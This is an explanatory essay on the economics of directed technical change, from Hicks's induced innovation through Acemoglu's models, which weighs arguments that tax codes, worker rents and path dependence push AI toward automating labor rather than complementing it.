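# Directed technical change and the case for steering AI toward complementing labor

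## Hicks's idea of induced innovation and the concepts behind it

Directed technical change is the economic theory that the pursuit of profit shapes which technologies people invent, and so which workers and owners gain from them. It holds that inventors favor the more profitable lines of research, whereas economists long treated technical progress as coming from outside the economy and raising everyone's productivity alike. The theory matters for artificial intelligence because the same advances can go into software that reads scans in place of a radiologist, or into software that helps a nurse make diagnoses that used to need a doctor. If incentives help determine the mix of these uses, then taxes, subsidies, public research money and rules can change it. Deliberately changing the mix is called steering.

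Hicks's idea began as an argument about wages, and explaining it requires three terms. A factor of production is an input that earns income, such as labor, skilled labor or capital. Its marginal product is the extra output from one more unit of it, with other inputs fixed. In a competitive market, firms hire until each factor's pay equals its marginal product. The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily one factor replaces another. It is the percentage change in the ratio in which firms use two factors, divided by the percentage change in their relative price that caused it. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of capital and firms respond by using 5 percent more capital per worker, σ is 0.5. If they use 20 percent more, σ is 2.

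Two factors are gross substitutes when σ is above 1 and gross complements when it is below 1. The dividing line is 1 because the effect of higher wages on the labor share, the fraction of income that goes to workers, changes direction there. If σ is 0.5, firms can replace few workers when wages rise, so labor's share of their costs rises. If σ is 2, they replace so many workers that labor's share falls.

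### Augmenting a factor and favoring it

A technology is factor-augmenting if it acts as though there were more of some factor, as when each worker comes to count for two. It is factor-biased if it raises one factor's marginal product relative to another's. The terms sound alike, and much confusion about who gains from technology comes from running them together. The standard way to keep them apart is the CES production function (for constant elasticity of substitution), in which output Y depends on labor L and capital K:

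Y = [γ(AL)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)(BK)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here A is the labor-augmenting technology, B is the capital-augmenting technology, and γ sets the weight of labor in production. Dividing labor's marginal product by capital's gives

[γ/(1 − γ)] × (A/B)^((σ−1)/σ) × (K/L)^(1/σ)

If A doubles and nothing else changes, labor's relative marginal product is multiplied by 2^((σ−1)/σ), which is 1.41 when σ = 2 and 0.5 when σ = 0.5. The table shows the results for an economy in which γ is two thirds and L, K, A and B all start at 1. The middle case, σ = 1, is the Cobb-Douglas limit.

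| | Before | A doubled, σ = 0.5 | A doubled, σ = 1 | A doubled, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.59 | 1.63 |
| Wage | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.20 |
| Return to capital | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Wage ÷ return to capital | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Labor share | 67% | 50% | 67% | 74% |

So an invention that is "labor-augmenting" in the strict sense can halve labor's pay relative to capital's. If a haulage firm's drivers can suddenly make twice as many deliveries, provided they have the trucks, then trucks become scarce relative to drivers and most of the gain goes to whoever owns the trucks. Wages still rise a little in the table. A small improvement lowers them outright only if σ is lower than capital's share of income. Conversely, augmenting capital raises labor's relative pay when σ is below 1, which is why the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz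 can advise augmenting capital to help workers.

Solow (1967), in *Some Recent Developments in the Theory of Production*, warned that an improvement specific to one factor may appear in A, in B, or in both, so a better-trained workforce does not necessarily show up in A, nor a better machine in B. Some changes do not fit the form at all, such as an invention that alters σ itself by making machines better substitutes for people.

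### Hicks's claim and the trouble with "dear" labor

The British economist John Hicks introduced the elasticity of substitution in *The Theory of Wages* (1932), in a chapter on how the gains from economic progress are distributed. He called an invention labor-saving if it raises capital's marginal product more than labor's, capital-saving if it does the reverse, and neutral if it raises both by the same proportion. A labor-saving invention is therefore biased toward capital and lowers labor's share of income, though it need not lower the wage.

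Hicks observed that labor-saving inventions seemed to be everywhere, while capital-saving ones were hard to name beyond the stock example of wireless. Part of this difference might be an illusion, since inventions that displace workers cause more friction and so attract more notice. But Hicks thought the main reason was that a change in the relative prices of factors of production is "itself a spur ...", specifically invention that uses less of the factor that has become more expensive. Capital in Europe had grown faster than the workforce for centuries, which made labor relatively more expensive. Hicks called the resulting inventions induced and all others autonomous. There was no particular reason for autonomous inventions to save more of one factor than the other, so inventions overall would be mostly labor-saving.

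Hicks was not very worried about wages. He thought the only threat to them came from inventions that a change in prices had prompted but that would have been profitable even at the old prices, and he expected these to matter little compared with the growth of capital and autonomous invention. He was more worried about labor's share of income, which he thought would probably fall in the periods when real wages rose fastest.

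Hicks's idea doesn't explain why nobody had already looked for an invention that would have been profitable at the old prices. W. E. G. Salter, an Australian economist, made a more general objection in *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960). He argued that firms want to lower total costs, and a dollar saved on machinery is worth as much as a dollar saved on wages, so a higher wage bill gives a firm no special reason to look for a process that saves labor. In a competitive market, every factor earns its marginal product, so none is expensive relative to what it contributes. Stiglitz (2006), in *Samuelson and the Factor Bias of Technological Change*, found the notion of "high" wages puzzling for much the same reason, because wages that rise with productivity are not high relative to it. He resolved the puzzle by dropping the assumptions of the textbook competitive market. Where workers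 are hard to find, quit easily or have little fear of dismissal, labor costs a firm more than the wage, and the firm has a reason to use less of it.

Economic historians, meanwhile, were using the idea with few such reservations. Erwin Rothbarth argued in 1946 that abundant land had kept American industrial wages high and pushed manufacturers toward labor-saving equipment. In a 1962 book, H. J. Habakkuk argued at length that scarce labor in the nineteenth century gave American firms a stronger motive than British ones to mechanize, and that American technology advanced faster as a result.

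Habakkuk's claim is broader than Hicks's, since it concerns how much firms innovate as well as what they invent. Daron Acemoglu (2009), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, worked out when it holds. Scarce labor speeds up technical advance if new technology lowers labor's marginal product, and slows it down if new technology raises it. In most growth models new technology raises labor's marginal product, and the long rise of wages alongside technology suggests that this has been true for much of history. Models in which machines take over workers' tasks tend to have the opposite effect. So Habakkuk may well be right about mechanization, but it doesn't follow that expensive labor encourages innovation in general.

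### Kennedy's frontier

In 1964, the British economist Charles Kennedy found a way around Salter's objection. In his model, each factor's share of total cost directs invention, and the bias can appear without any change in prices. Acemoglu (2001) restates the argument in modern form in *Factor Prices and Technical Change*.

Each year a firm can raise the productivity of its labor at some rate a and that of its capital at some rate b. More of one means less of the other. The curve of best available combinations is the innovation possibilities frontier. It slopes downward and bows outward, so each further step toward capital augmentation costs more labor augmentation than the step before. If s is labor's share of costs, then at given quantities of labor and capital the firm's unit costs fall at the rate

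R = s·a + (1 − s)·b

and the firm picks the point on the frontier where R is greatest. There the last percentage point of b costs exactly (1 − s)/s percentage points of a.

In a made-up example, a firm's innovation frontier is a = 2 − b/2 − b²/4, where a and b are the percentages by which it cuts the labor and capital needed per unit of output each year. When labor is half of costs, the firm does best with a = 1.25 and b = 1. When labor is two thirds of costs, it does best with a = 2 and b = 0, putting all its effort into saving labor. It still values a dollar saved on labor the same as a dollar saved on capital, as Salter said it should. But it now spends twice as much on labor as on capital, so a 1 percent saving on labor is worth twice as much as a 1 percent saving on capital.

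The choice then feeds back on the shares. If σ is below 1 and labor becomes more expensive, labor's share of costs rises and firms turn to labor-augmenting inventions. As the σ = 0.5 column of the table shows, these lower labor's relative marginal product and bring its share back down, so the process corrects itself. If σ is above 1, more expensive labor reduces labor's share, so firms turn to capital-augmenting inventions, which reduce it further, and the cycle repeats. Solow noted that the economy then moves toward an extreme. In both cases, induced invention is labor-saving in Hicks's sense.

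Hicks had already tried to determine which case described the British economy. Property's share of home-produced income fell from about 34 percent in 1880 to about 31 percent in 1913, so Hicks inferred that σ was somewhat below 1 in those years. Property's share must have risen a good deal over earlier centuries, so σ had been above 1 at some stage. The inference is rough because Hicks's elasticity combined the effects of induced inventions with those of ordinary substitution between known methods.

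In 1965, Emmanuel Drandakis and Edmund Phelps put Kennedy's frontier into a full growth model in which households save a constant fraction of income. They proved the stability result, that the economy converges to constant factor shares as long as σ is below 1. They also showed that it settles where b is zero and all technical progress augments labor. Effective capital can grow through saving as well as technology, but with a given workforce, effective labor can grow only through technology. As long as inventions keep raising capital's productivity, saving therefore makes effective capital grow faster than effective labor. With σ below 1, capital's share then falls, and firms shift their effort toward augmenting labor until b reaches zero. The slope of the frontier at that point determines the labor share, whatever fraction of income people save. On the made-up frontier above, that share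 is two thirds.

This result was attractive at the time because it gave a reason for progress to augment labor alone. Growth theorists had needed that assumption to reproduce the steady ratio of capital to output, which Nicholas Kaldor had listed among the regularities of modern growth. Brugger and Gehrke (2016), in *The Neoclassical Approach to Induced Technical Change*, find the same motive throughout the history of the subject, as economists turned to induced technical change to explain puzzles about income shares that standard growth theory could not solve.

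That reason depends on the frontier staying fixed, though, and Paul Samuelson was not convinced that it does. Samuelson (1965), in *A Theory of Induced Innovation along Kennedy-Weizsäcker Lines*, took up the trade-off that Kennedy and the German economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker had proposed. One difficulty he raised was that the trade-off may depend on factor shares. Solow explained that if labor makes up 70 or 80 percent of costs, it is a larger target, and savings on it may be easier to find. In at least one version of the model, this removes the presumption that progress will augment labor. Solow found it "depressing" to think how hard it would be to get evidence on any of these questions.

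### Research that nobody pays for

William Nordhaus published the most damaging criticism in 1973. Nobody in these models does the research, finances it or prices its results. Firms move along a frontier that costs nothing to reach and whose shape doesn't depend on their past choices. The theory therefore explained the direction of technology by assuming a menu of technologies that it left unexplained. Nordhaus and Samuelson also doubted that a firm would maximize its current rate of cost reduction instead of its profits over time.

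The modelers made that odd assumption because a firm that chooses its technology along with its labor and capital faces increasing returns. Doubling L and K doubles output, and doubling A and B as well quadruples it. A firm that takes prices as given would then want to expand without limit, so the model has no solution. There would also be no money to pay inventors, because with constant returns to labor and capital, paying each its marginal product uses up all of output. For research to earn a return, some firms must sell above cost, so the model needs firms with market power.

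In the 1960s growth theorists had no workable way to include such firms, and Acemoglu (2014), in *Localized and Biased Technologies*, attributes the field's stall to this gap. The agricultural economist Hans Binswanger rebuilt the theory in the 1970s around research as a costly investment, and empirical work on farming continued, but the general theory made little progress for about 25 years. Paul Romer's 1990 growth model filled the gap with inventors who hold a monopoly on what they invent and recover their research costs from the markup. But Romer's inventors had only one kind of technology to work on. Papers by Acemoglu in 1998 and Michael Kiley in 1999 first let inventors choose which factor to invent for, and Acemoglu (2001), in *Directed Technical Change*, then set out a simple framework for the forces that govern that choice.

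## Acemoglu's model of what directs technology

Acemoglu published the framework in 2002 and derives it step by step in *14.452 Economic Growth* (2024), his lecture notes for graduate students at MIT. The model has two factors of production, L and Z. L is usually unskilled labor and Z skilled labor, though Z can also stand for capital or land. Each factor makes its own good with its own kind of machine, and the economy combines the two goods into final output with an elasticity of substitution ε. In a hospital, for instance, nurses and surgeons use different devices, and patients need the services of both.

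The good that uses L has the production function

Y_L = [1/(1 − β)] × (sum of x^(1−β) over all N_L types of machine) × L^β

where x is the quantity of each type. The good that uses Z has the same form, with N_Z types of machine that only Z can operate. The parameter β, between 0 and 1, is the share of a good's revenue that goes to the workers instead of the machine makers. Technical progress consists of new types of machine, so N_L and N_Z play the part that A and B played in the CES function.

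### From profits to the direction of research

Whoever invents a type of machine holds a permanent patent on it and is its only seller. If the machine works with L, producers buy (p_L/m)^(1/β) × L units, where p_L is the price of the good they make and m is the price of the machine. With demand of that shape, every patent holder does best by charging the same fixed markup over cost. In convenient units the machine sells for 1 and costs 1 − β to make, which leaves a profit of β per unit, or β × p_L^(1/β) × L in all. On a steady growth path the patent is worth that profit divided by the interest rate. Dividing the value of a patent on a Z-machine by the value of one on an L-machine gives

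V_Z/V_L = (p_Z/p_L)^(1/β) × (Z/L)

The term in prices is the price effect, which draws inventors toward the factor whose product is expensive, usually the scarce one. The term Z/L is the market size effect, which draws them toward the factor that offers a larger market for their machines, usually the abundant one.

These effects pull against each other. If Z becomes more plentiful, Z-machines have more users, but the good they help to make gets cheaper. The outcome depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between the factors themselves, which in this model equals 1 + (ε − 1)β. Solving for the prices turns the ratio into

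V_Z/V_L ∝ (N_Z/N_L)^(−1/σ) × (Z/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

(The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".) A larger Z/L therefore favors inventing Z-machines when σ is above 1 and L-machines when σ is below 1.

Anyone may enter research. A unit of final output spent on it yields η_L new types of L-machine or η_Z new types of Z-machine, so both kinds of research continue only if η_L V_L = η_Z V_Z. Suppose Z-patents are worth more. All research then goes into Z-machines, the good they produce becomes cheaper, and the value of a Z-patent falls until the two kinds pay equally. In the long run this leaves

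N_Z/N_L ∝ (Z/L)^(σ−1)

Acemoglu's model includes the paid research that Nordhaus had found missing from the models of the 1960s. It also keeps Kennedy's central point, because the patent profits in each sector are proportional to the sector's revenue. Hémous and Olsen (2021), in *Directed Technical Change in Labor and Environmental Economics*, therefore describe the incentive to innovate both in terms of revenue shares and in terms of price and market size.

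Pay follows from the same equations. For a given technology, relative pay is

w_Z/w_L ∝ (N_Z/N_L)^((σ−1)/σ) × (Z/L)^(−1/σ)

so it varies with (Z/L)^(−1/σ), and a more plentiful factor always earns relatively less. Putting in the long-run value of N_Z/N_L changes the exponent to σ − 2, which can be positive.

### Doubling the supply of skill

Suppose that the number of skilled workers per unskilled worker doubles and σ is 1.5. Z-machines then have twice as many users relative to L-machines, but the price term falls by 37 percent, so a patent on a Z-machine gains 26 percent in value relative to a patent on an L-machine. Inventors switch to Z-machines until the number of Z-machine types has risen 41 percent relative to the number of L-machine types. The relative pay of skilled workers drops 37 percent at first, then recovers to 29 percent below where it started. If σ is 2.5 instead, their relative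 pay drops 24 percent at first but ends 41 percent above where it started. The table gives these cases and two others.

| σ | Types of Z-machine relative to L-machine | Relative pay of Z, technology fixed | Relative pay of Z, technology adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −29% | −75% | −65% |
| 1.5 | +41% | −37% | −29% |
| 2.0 | +100% | −29% | no change |
| 2.5 | +183% | −24% | +41% |

In every row, the adjustment of technology raises the relative pay of the factor that became more plentiful. Acemoglu calls this weak bias, and it holds for any σ other than 1, where technology has no effect on relative pay. It holds in the row for 0.5, even though inventors there turn away from Z-machines, because augmenting a factor lowers its relative marginal product when σ is below 1. Having relatively fewer machines for Z therefore raises Z's relative pay. Induced technology multiplies relative pay by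 (Z/L) raised to the power (σ − 1)²/σ, which cannot be negative because σ is positive and the numerator is a square.

Strong bias occurs when the adjustment outweighs the original fall in relative pay, which requires σ above 2. The long-run demand curve for skill then slopes upward, so an increase in the number of skilled workers raises their pay relative to that of unskilled workers. This reversal of the usual effect of supply on price can happen because using an idea does not use it up. The same design can serve a thousand surgeons or a million, so a larger profession makes more designs profitable, and every member works with all of them. In *Equilibrium Bias of Technology* (2007), Acemoglu showed that results of this kind hold in a much wider class of models with factor-augmenting technology, so they do not depend on the particular functions above.

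Acemoglu reports that most estimates of σ for skilled and unskilled workers lie between 1.4 and 2. In the basic model, these values are too low for strong bias, so new technology would reduce the fall in skilled workers' relative pay without reversing it.

### When research builds on earlier research

The basic model leaves out what Acemoglu calls state dependence, meaning that past work on a problem makes further work on it easier. To include it, he assigns research to a fixed number of scientists and adds a parameter δ. Progress in either kind of machine helps later research on both kinds equally when δ = 0, and only research on the same kind when δ = 1.

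State dependence strengthens the response of technology, so strong bias requires only σ > 2 − δ. If σ is 1.6, well inside the range of estimates, and the relative supply of skill doubles, skilled workers' relative pay ends 24 percent lower when δ = 0. When δ = 0.5, the exponent on Z/L becomes (σ − 2 + δ)/(1 − δσ) = 0.5, and their relative pay ends 41 percent higher. The sign of the long-run effect therefore depends on δ, which Acemoglu concedes is hard to measure.

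A high enough δ also upsets the balance between the two kinds of research. If σ is above 1/δ, whichever technology starts far enough ahead attracts all the scientists, their work puts it further ahead, and the other never advances. This lock-in would require a δ above about 0.7 if σ is 1.4, or above 0.5 if σ is 2.

The standard example is energy. Better solar panels do little for coal mining, so δ is close to 1. Clean and dirty energy also substitute well for each other. Fossil fuels had a long head start, and in the model an economy without climate policy keeps improving them. A carbon tax and subsidies for clean research can move scientists to clean technology. Hémous and Olsen explain that if the two inputs are close enough substitutes, a temporary policy is enough, because clean technology eventually catches up and the market favors it from then on. Until it catches up, the economy loses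 out because scientists are improving the less productive technology, and this loss grows with every year that the policy is delayed.

### College graduates and artisans

Acemoglu first developed the theory in 1998 to explain a puzzle about American wages. In the 1970s the supply of college graduates grew fast, and their pay advantage over other workers, the college premium, fell. In the 1980s the premium rose steeply even though the number of graduates kept growing. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz explain the rise by a steady trend in technology that favors skill, which they take as given. Acemoglu argues that the growing supply of graduates caused it. In his account, technology changes slowly, so at first the economy moved along its old demand curve and the premium fell. Then firms began to develop technology for the larger educated workforce, and the premium rose.

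The timing of the rise fits the model, but its size is harder to explain. Without state dependence and with σ below 2, the premium should have recovered only part of what it lost. It could exceed its old level only with a fairly high δ or some outside push toward skill. The arrival of cheap computers is an obvious candidate for such a push, but one episode is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

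The theory also applies to the nineteenth century, when new technology favored less skilled workers. Interchangeable parts let manufacturers replace skilled artisans with less skilled workers, first in firearms and later in clocks, locks, sewing machines and bicycles. A theory in which technology simply favors skill has difficulty explaining this. Acemoglu's model attributes it to the large growth in the number of unskilled workers in the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, which made it more profitable to invent machines for them. The lecture notes present this as an interpretation consistent with the population record, and it has less evidence behind it than the model's explanation of the college premium.

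When Z is capital, the model also helps explain why technical progress augments labor. If σ is below 1, inventors respond to capital accumulation by augmenting labor more than capital. The model produces purely labor-augmenting progress, the result growth theorists of the 1960s wanted, only in the extreme case δ = 1.

### Scarce labor again

Acemoglu's 2010 paper on labor scarcity separates the direction of technical change from its amount to address an apparent conflict between weak bias and Habakkuk's claim that scarce labor encourages innovation. If technology favors whatever is plentiful, scarce labor should lead to technology that is worse for labor, and it's unclear why that should mean more innovation.

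When labor becomes scarcer, the economy may develop more new technology or less, depending on whether that technology lowers or raises labor's marginal product. In both cases, the change in technology leaves labor's marginal product lower than it would otherwise be. If technology complements workers, a smaller workforce means fewer users for each invention, so the economy develops less of a technology that would have raised labor's marginal product. If technology replaces workers, scarcity leads to more of it, which lowers labor's marginal product.

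In the economic historian Robert Allen's account of the Industrial Revolution, new technology replaced labor. The spinning jenny spread quickly in high-wage Britain but slowly in France and India, where it saved less money. Acemoglu thinks this account may fit the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries but not today's industrial economies.

Labor scarcity can induce technological progress only if the economy also has some market power or knowledge spillovers. If each firm chooses and pays for its own technology under perfect competition, firms already choose the technology that maximizes output net of its cost. A small shift away from that choice therefore cannot count as an advance, however scarce labor becomes.

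In a competitive labor market, a minimum wage works much like a fall in the supply of labor, so the same condition applies to it. Higher wages may prompt employers to turn to machines rather than find more productive uses for their workers. Acemoglu's 2002 paper suggests this as one explanation for continental Europe's turn toward capital after the large wage increases of the 1970s.

### Prices, patients and aging workers

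Testing the theory requires a change in prices or market size that new technology didn't cause, and energy prices provide one. In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, Popp studied US patents from 1970 to 1994, a period that included both oil shocks, and used citations between patents to measure how useful existing knowledge was. Higher prices and better existing knowledge each led to significantly more energy-saving inventions. Hémous and Olsen report the long-run elasticity as 0.35, so a lasting 10 percent rise in energy prices goes with about 3.5 percent more patenting. This supports the price effect, and the role of existing knowledge is consistent with research building on itself. However, Popp studied only one country, and other things also changed during those decades.

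Acemoglu and Joshua Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used medicines to test the market size effect. As the American baby boomers grew older, the market shrank for drugs that young people use and grew for drugs that middle-aged people use. Comparing categories of drugs from 1970 to 2000, they found that a 1 percent larger potential market led to 4 to 6 percent more new drugs in the category. The count includes generic copies, which are not inventions, but the number of new non-generic drugs also rose with market size. This is probably the cleanest of the tests, because the changes in market size came from births decades before the research, which drug companies could not influence.

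A cotton shortage provides rare and unusually direct evidence of strong bias, though for a raw material rather than a kind of worker. When the American Civil War cut off supplies to Britain's mills, Indian cotton became relatively abundant, but it was harder to prepare for spinning. The economic historian Walker Hanlon found a burst of new spinning patents that seem to have been aimed at this problem. The price of Indian cotton then rose relative to American cotton, although there was relatively more of it.

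The evidence for labor is newer and thinner. In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared countries, measuring aging by the increase in the ratio of older workers to those between 21 and 55, who do most of the manual work in factories. Aging alone accounted for about 35 percent of the variation between countries in the adoption of industrial robots from 1993 to 2014. Countries such as Germany, Japan and South Korea differ from others in more than age, so it matters that the link was stronger in industries that depend more on middle-aged workers. Aging was also associated with more robotics patents, the finding to which Hémous and Olsen give the most weight because patents are evidence of invention rather than adoption.

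Hémous and Olsen, with Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Carlo Zanella, also measured the effect of wages directly. A few large companies make most automation machinery and sell it around the world, so the wages that matter to them are the ones their customers pay. The four economists estimated those wages from the countries where each company had patented earlier. A 1 percent rise in low-skill wages led to 2 to 4 percent more automation patents but had no significant effect on other machinery patents. After Germany's Hartz reforms made its labor market more flexible, foreign firms that sold heavily to Germany cut back on automation inventions relative to others.

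No one has yet run a test of this kind on AI tools. *The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026) has a title that recalls Acemoglu's, but it models how workers adopt AI tools and takes the tools themselves as given. Each tool performs a fixed mix of tasks, and supervising it takes up the worker's time. A worker adopts a tool if its mix contains enough tasks that are both valuable in the job and hard for that worker. Once a tool is barely good enough for anyone, a small improvement greatly widens the range of tools worth using. This matters for market size because it helps determine how many people will use a given invention. But the paper mentions only in passing that market incentives may shape the tools themselves, which is the question directed technical change addresses.

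### What a planner would choose

None of this evidence shows that the market chooses the wrong direction. In the basic model, a social planner would choose the bias of technology by the same equations as the market, because patent holders overcharge by the same proportion for both kinds of machines. Their markup holds back production and research. A planner who supplied machines at cost would raise the value of every invention by the same factor, so the ratio V_Z/V_L would keep its form. The planner would pay for more research but divide the resulting technologies between L and Z exactly as the market does.

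Arguing that the market steers technology in the wrong direction therefore requires adding something to the basic model. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu 2023) adds markups that differ between technologies and side effects such as pollution, and uses rough estimates of both to suggest that the resulting distortions can be substantial. Without such additions, the planner would choose the same direction as the market, even if it left skilled workers 41 percent further ahead of unskilled ones. But the planner in this model acts for a single representative household, so which workers earn the income doesn't affect the planner's choice.

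## Why Acemoglu and Restrepo think markets automate too much

In Acemoglu's 2002 model, every machine works alongside a particular kind of worker, so no invention can replace a worker. Acemoglu and Restrepo have since developed a model in which machines can do workers' jobs, and they use it to argue that markets automate more than is efficient. If they are right, a planner has a reason to redirect technology even if it doesn't care how income is distributed.

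### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) models production as a set of tasks, ordered by how productive people are relative to machines, from lowest to highest. Each unit of task x costs w/ψ_L(x) if done by a worker who costs w and completes ψ_L(x) units, or R/ψ_K(x) if done by a machine that rents for R and completes ψ_K(x) units. Firms choose the cheaper method, so machines do every task up to a threshold θ, which automation raises, and people do the rest.

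Automation takes tasks away from workers (the displacement effect), but it also makes production cheaper, which raises demand for the tasks people still do (the productivity effect). In a hypothetical economy, buyers spend the same amount on every task and machines do 40 percent of them, so labor's share is 60 percent. A new machine then takes over another 1 percent of all tasks, while the total amounts of labor and capital stay the same.

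| Machine's cost in the automated tasks, relative to the worker's | Output | Average wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.1% | −1.6% | 60% → 59% |
| 50% | +0.7% | −1.0% | 60% → 59% |
| 10% | +2.3% | +0.6% | 60% → 59% |

The labor share falls by the same amount in every row, but the wage depends on how much the machine saves. In this example, the wage rises only if the machine costs less than about a fifth as much as the worker, though wages would be higher if people responded by building more capital. Acemoglu and Restrepo call a technology "so-so" if it is just good enough for firms to adopt. It displaces as many workers as a brilliant one but produces little extra output to offset the displacement.

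New tasks raise the labor share, while automation lowers it. When farms mechanized in the late nineteenth century, agriculture needed fewer people, but manufacturing and services created new kinds of clerical and specialized factory jobs. In this account, wages kept up with productivity for two centuries because new tasks appeared about as fast as machines took over old ones.

### The labor share and new work since 1940

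American figures suggest that this balance has changed. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) report in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that labor's share of value added in manufacturing fell from 74 percent in 1981 to 46 percent in 2016. Its share of national income fell from 58 to 52 percent. The share had risen over the first eight decades of the twentieth century, despite plenty of automation.

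They also cite an estimate by David Autor and colleagues that more than six in ten workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. Until 1980, new work appeared across the range of occupations, including skilled factory and office jobs. After 1980, automation removed many production and clerical jobs, while much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs. These usually require more education, so much of the new work was out of reach for the people whose jobs had gone.

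Automation is only one possible cause of the falling labor share. In a comment published with the 2020 tax paper, the economist Eric Zwick pointed out that manufacturing accounts for most of the decline. Until 2000, a rising contribution from services fully offset the decline in manufacturing. Zwick thought there was strong evidence that trade and offshoring contributed, and found only a modest link between an industry's exposure to automation and its job losses.

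The task model also gives a reason not to be alarmed. In *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), Acemoglu and Restrepo let inventors choose between automating old tasks and creating new ones. Automation makes labor cheaper relative to capital, which makes further automation less profitable and new tasks for people more profitable, so research shifts back toward new tasks. Unless capital is so cheap that automating everything is profitable, the economy settles on a path where the two kinds of invention keep pace with each other and the labor share is steady. However, this correction requires wages to fall relative to the cost of capital, and the resulting balance need not be efficient.

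### The wrong kind of AI

In *The Wrong Kind of AI?*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) applied this reasoning to AI, which they describe as a platform that developers can take in many directions. For example, software that tracks how each pupil learns could make individual teaching possible and increase the demand for teachers. Most commercial AI at the time instead automated existing tasks, such as recognizing images or answering customers. They worried that AI was moving into work that people do well, where machines would raise output only slightly. That worry weakens as AI improves, because in their own model a machine that is far cheaper than the worker raises output a lot.

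Some of Acemoglu and Restrepo's reasons for distrusting the market apply to all research. For example, inventors collect only part of the benefit of their ideas, which explains why there is too little innovation but not why innovation would favor automation. Their case for a bias toward automation depends on taxes, wages that exceed workers' outside options, path dependence, and the aims of the people who build AI.

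### Taxes on labor and machines

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo put the effective US tax on labor at 25.5 percent, mainly payroll and income tax, or 33.5 percent counting the public benefits people lose by working. The effective tax on equipment and software fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to 10 percent in the 2010s, and to 5 percent after the 2017 tax law. With a gap this large, a firm may profit from replacing a worker with a machine even if the machine costs more than the worker before tax.

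They calculate that the best taxes would be about 18 percent on labor and 27 percent on capital. Moving to those rates from the system of the 2010s would raise employment by 4 percent and the labor share by 0.8 percentage points. Welfare would rise much less, by the equivalent of 0.38 percent more consumption.

These results depend on how strongly the supply of capital responds to its after-tax return. The best tax on capital is lower when that response is stronger. The authors assume an elasticity of 0.65, whereas Zwick cites estimates between 6 and 14. In another published comment, Lawrence Katz noted that capital moves easily between countries, which also suggests a higher elasticity. The authors find that the tax system is still biased against labor at an elasticity of 1, but that is far below the range Zwick cites.

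The 2025 tax law cut taxes on machines again by permanently restoring the immediate deduction of the full cost of equipment and software, which had been phasing out. The Congressional Research Service (2025), in *Marginal Effective Tax Rates*, estimates that the rate on new corporate investment fell from 10.8 to 3.3 percent for equipment and from 20.2 to 1.8 percent for prepackaged software. Its method differs from the 2020 paper's, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. But the law's income tax cuts mostly extended existing rates, so the gap between taxes on labor and taxes on machines almost certainly widened.

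Analysts disagree about whether an immediate deduction favors machines. ITEP, a tax policy think tank, thinks it does, because a firm that buys a $500,000 machine can deduct the cost at once, while a firm that pays a worker $500,000 over ten years deducts the wages over the same period. But in both cases the firm deducts the money when it spends it. In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, Adam Michel rejects the claim that the tax code undertaxes capital relative to labor.

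Suppose a firm taxed at 21 percent spends $100 on a machine and gets back $110 a year later. Deducting the full price right away saves the firm $21, so the machine costs it $79, and after tax it keeps $86.90 of the $110. That is a 10 percent return, the same as with no tax. Spending $100 on wages to earn $110 a year later would give the same return, so Michel's side has a point about the firm's own tax. The tax gap between labor and machines comes from the payroll and income taxes on the worker's pay, which are larger than the taxes that investors typically pay on the machine's return.

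Evidence on how these tax breaks affect jobs does not strongly support the theory. One study compared US counties that were more and less exposed to faster deductions for equipment. Employment rose 2 percent in the more exposed counties and wages did not change. Another study found that firms buying more equipment in response to the tax breaks hired more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones. This finding fits the idea that machines displace some workers, but it doesn't show that the tax breaks reduce employment overall.

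The calculations also concern which machines firms buy, whereas directed technical change is about which machines people invent. But a tax break that increases sales of labor-replacing machines also makes developing them more profitable. The 2020 paper sketches this extension but leaves estimating the size of the effect to later work.

### Workers who earn more than their outside options

Many workers earn more than they could elsewhere, because they have bargaining power or their employer pays extra to keep them motivated. Economists call the difference a rent. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour and could earn $20 in another job. A machine that does the same work for $25 an hour saves the firm $5, but the economy spends $25 on machinery to free labor worth $20. The worker loses the $10 rent and the firm gains only $5 of it, so society loses the other $5.

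Firms therefore have the strongest reason to automate the jobs with the highest rents, whether or not machines are best at them. Acemoglu and Restrepo found this pattern in American data from 1980 to 2016. In a 2024 working paper, they estimated that the loss of rents offset 60 to 90 percent of the productivity gains from automation. This is probably the most important evidence for their case, because it tries to measure a loss that firms ignore. But it covers industrial robots and earlier software, and nobody has produced a similar estimate for current AI. Katz also noted that American workers have lost bargaining power over recent decades, which should have weakened the incentive to automate high-rent jobs while the tax incentive grew.

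### Path dependence and the aim of replacing people

Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that once one approach to AI gains a lead, researchers and companies follow it even if another would be more productive. This is the state dependence in Acemoglu's earlier model, where research builds most easily on past research of the same kind. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson add that the leading AI firms have built their businesses on selling automation software, and that start-ups design products those firms will want to buy.

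None of them measures how strong this effect is in AI. It may be weak in the underlying technology, since better language models can improve both an automated call center and an assistant for electricians. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson describe pro-worker AI as a different vision for using AI rather than a fundamentally distinct technology. The argument is more persuasive for products, sales teams and customer relationships, which are harder to move from one use to another.

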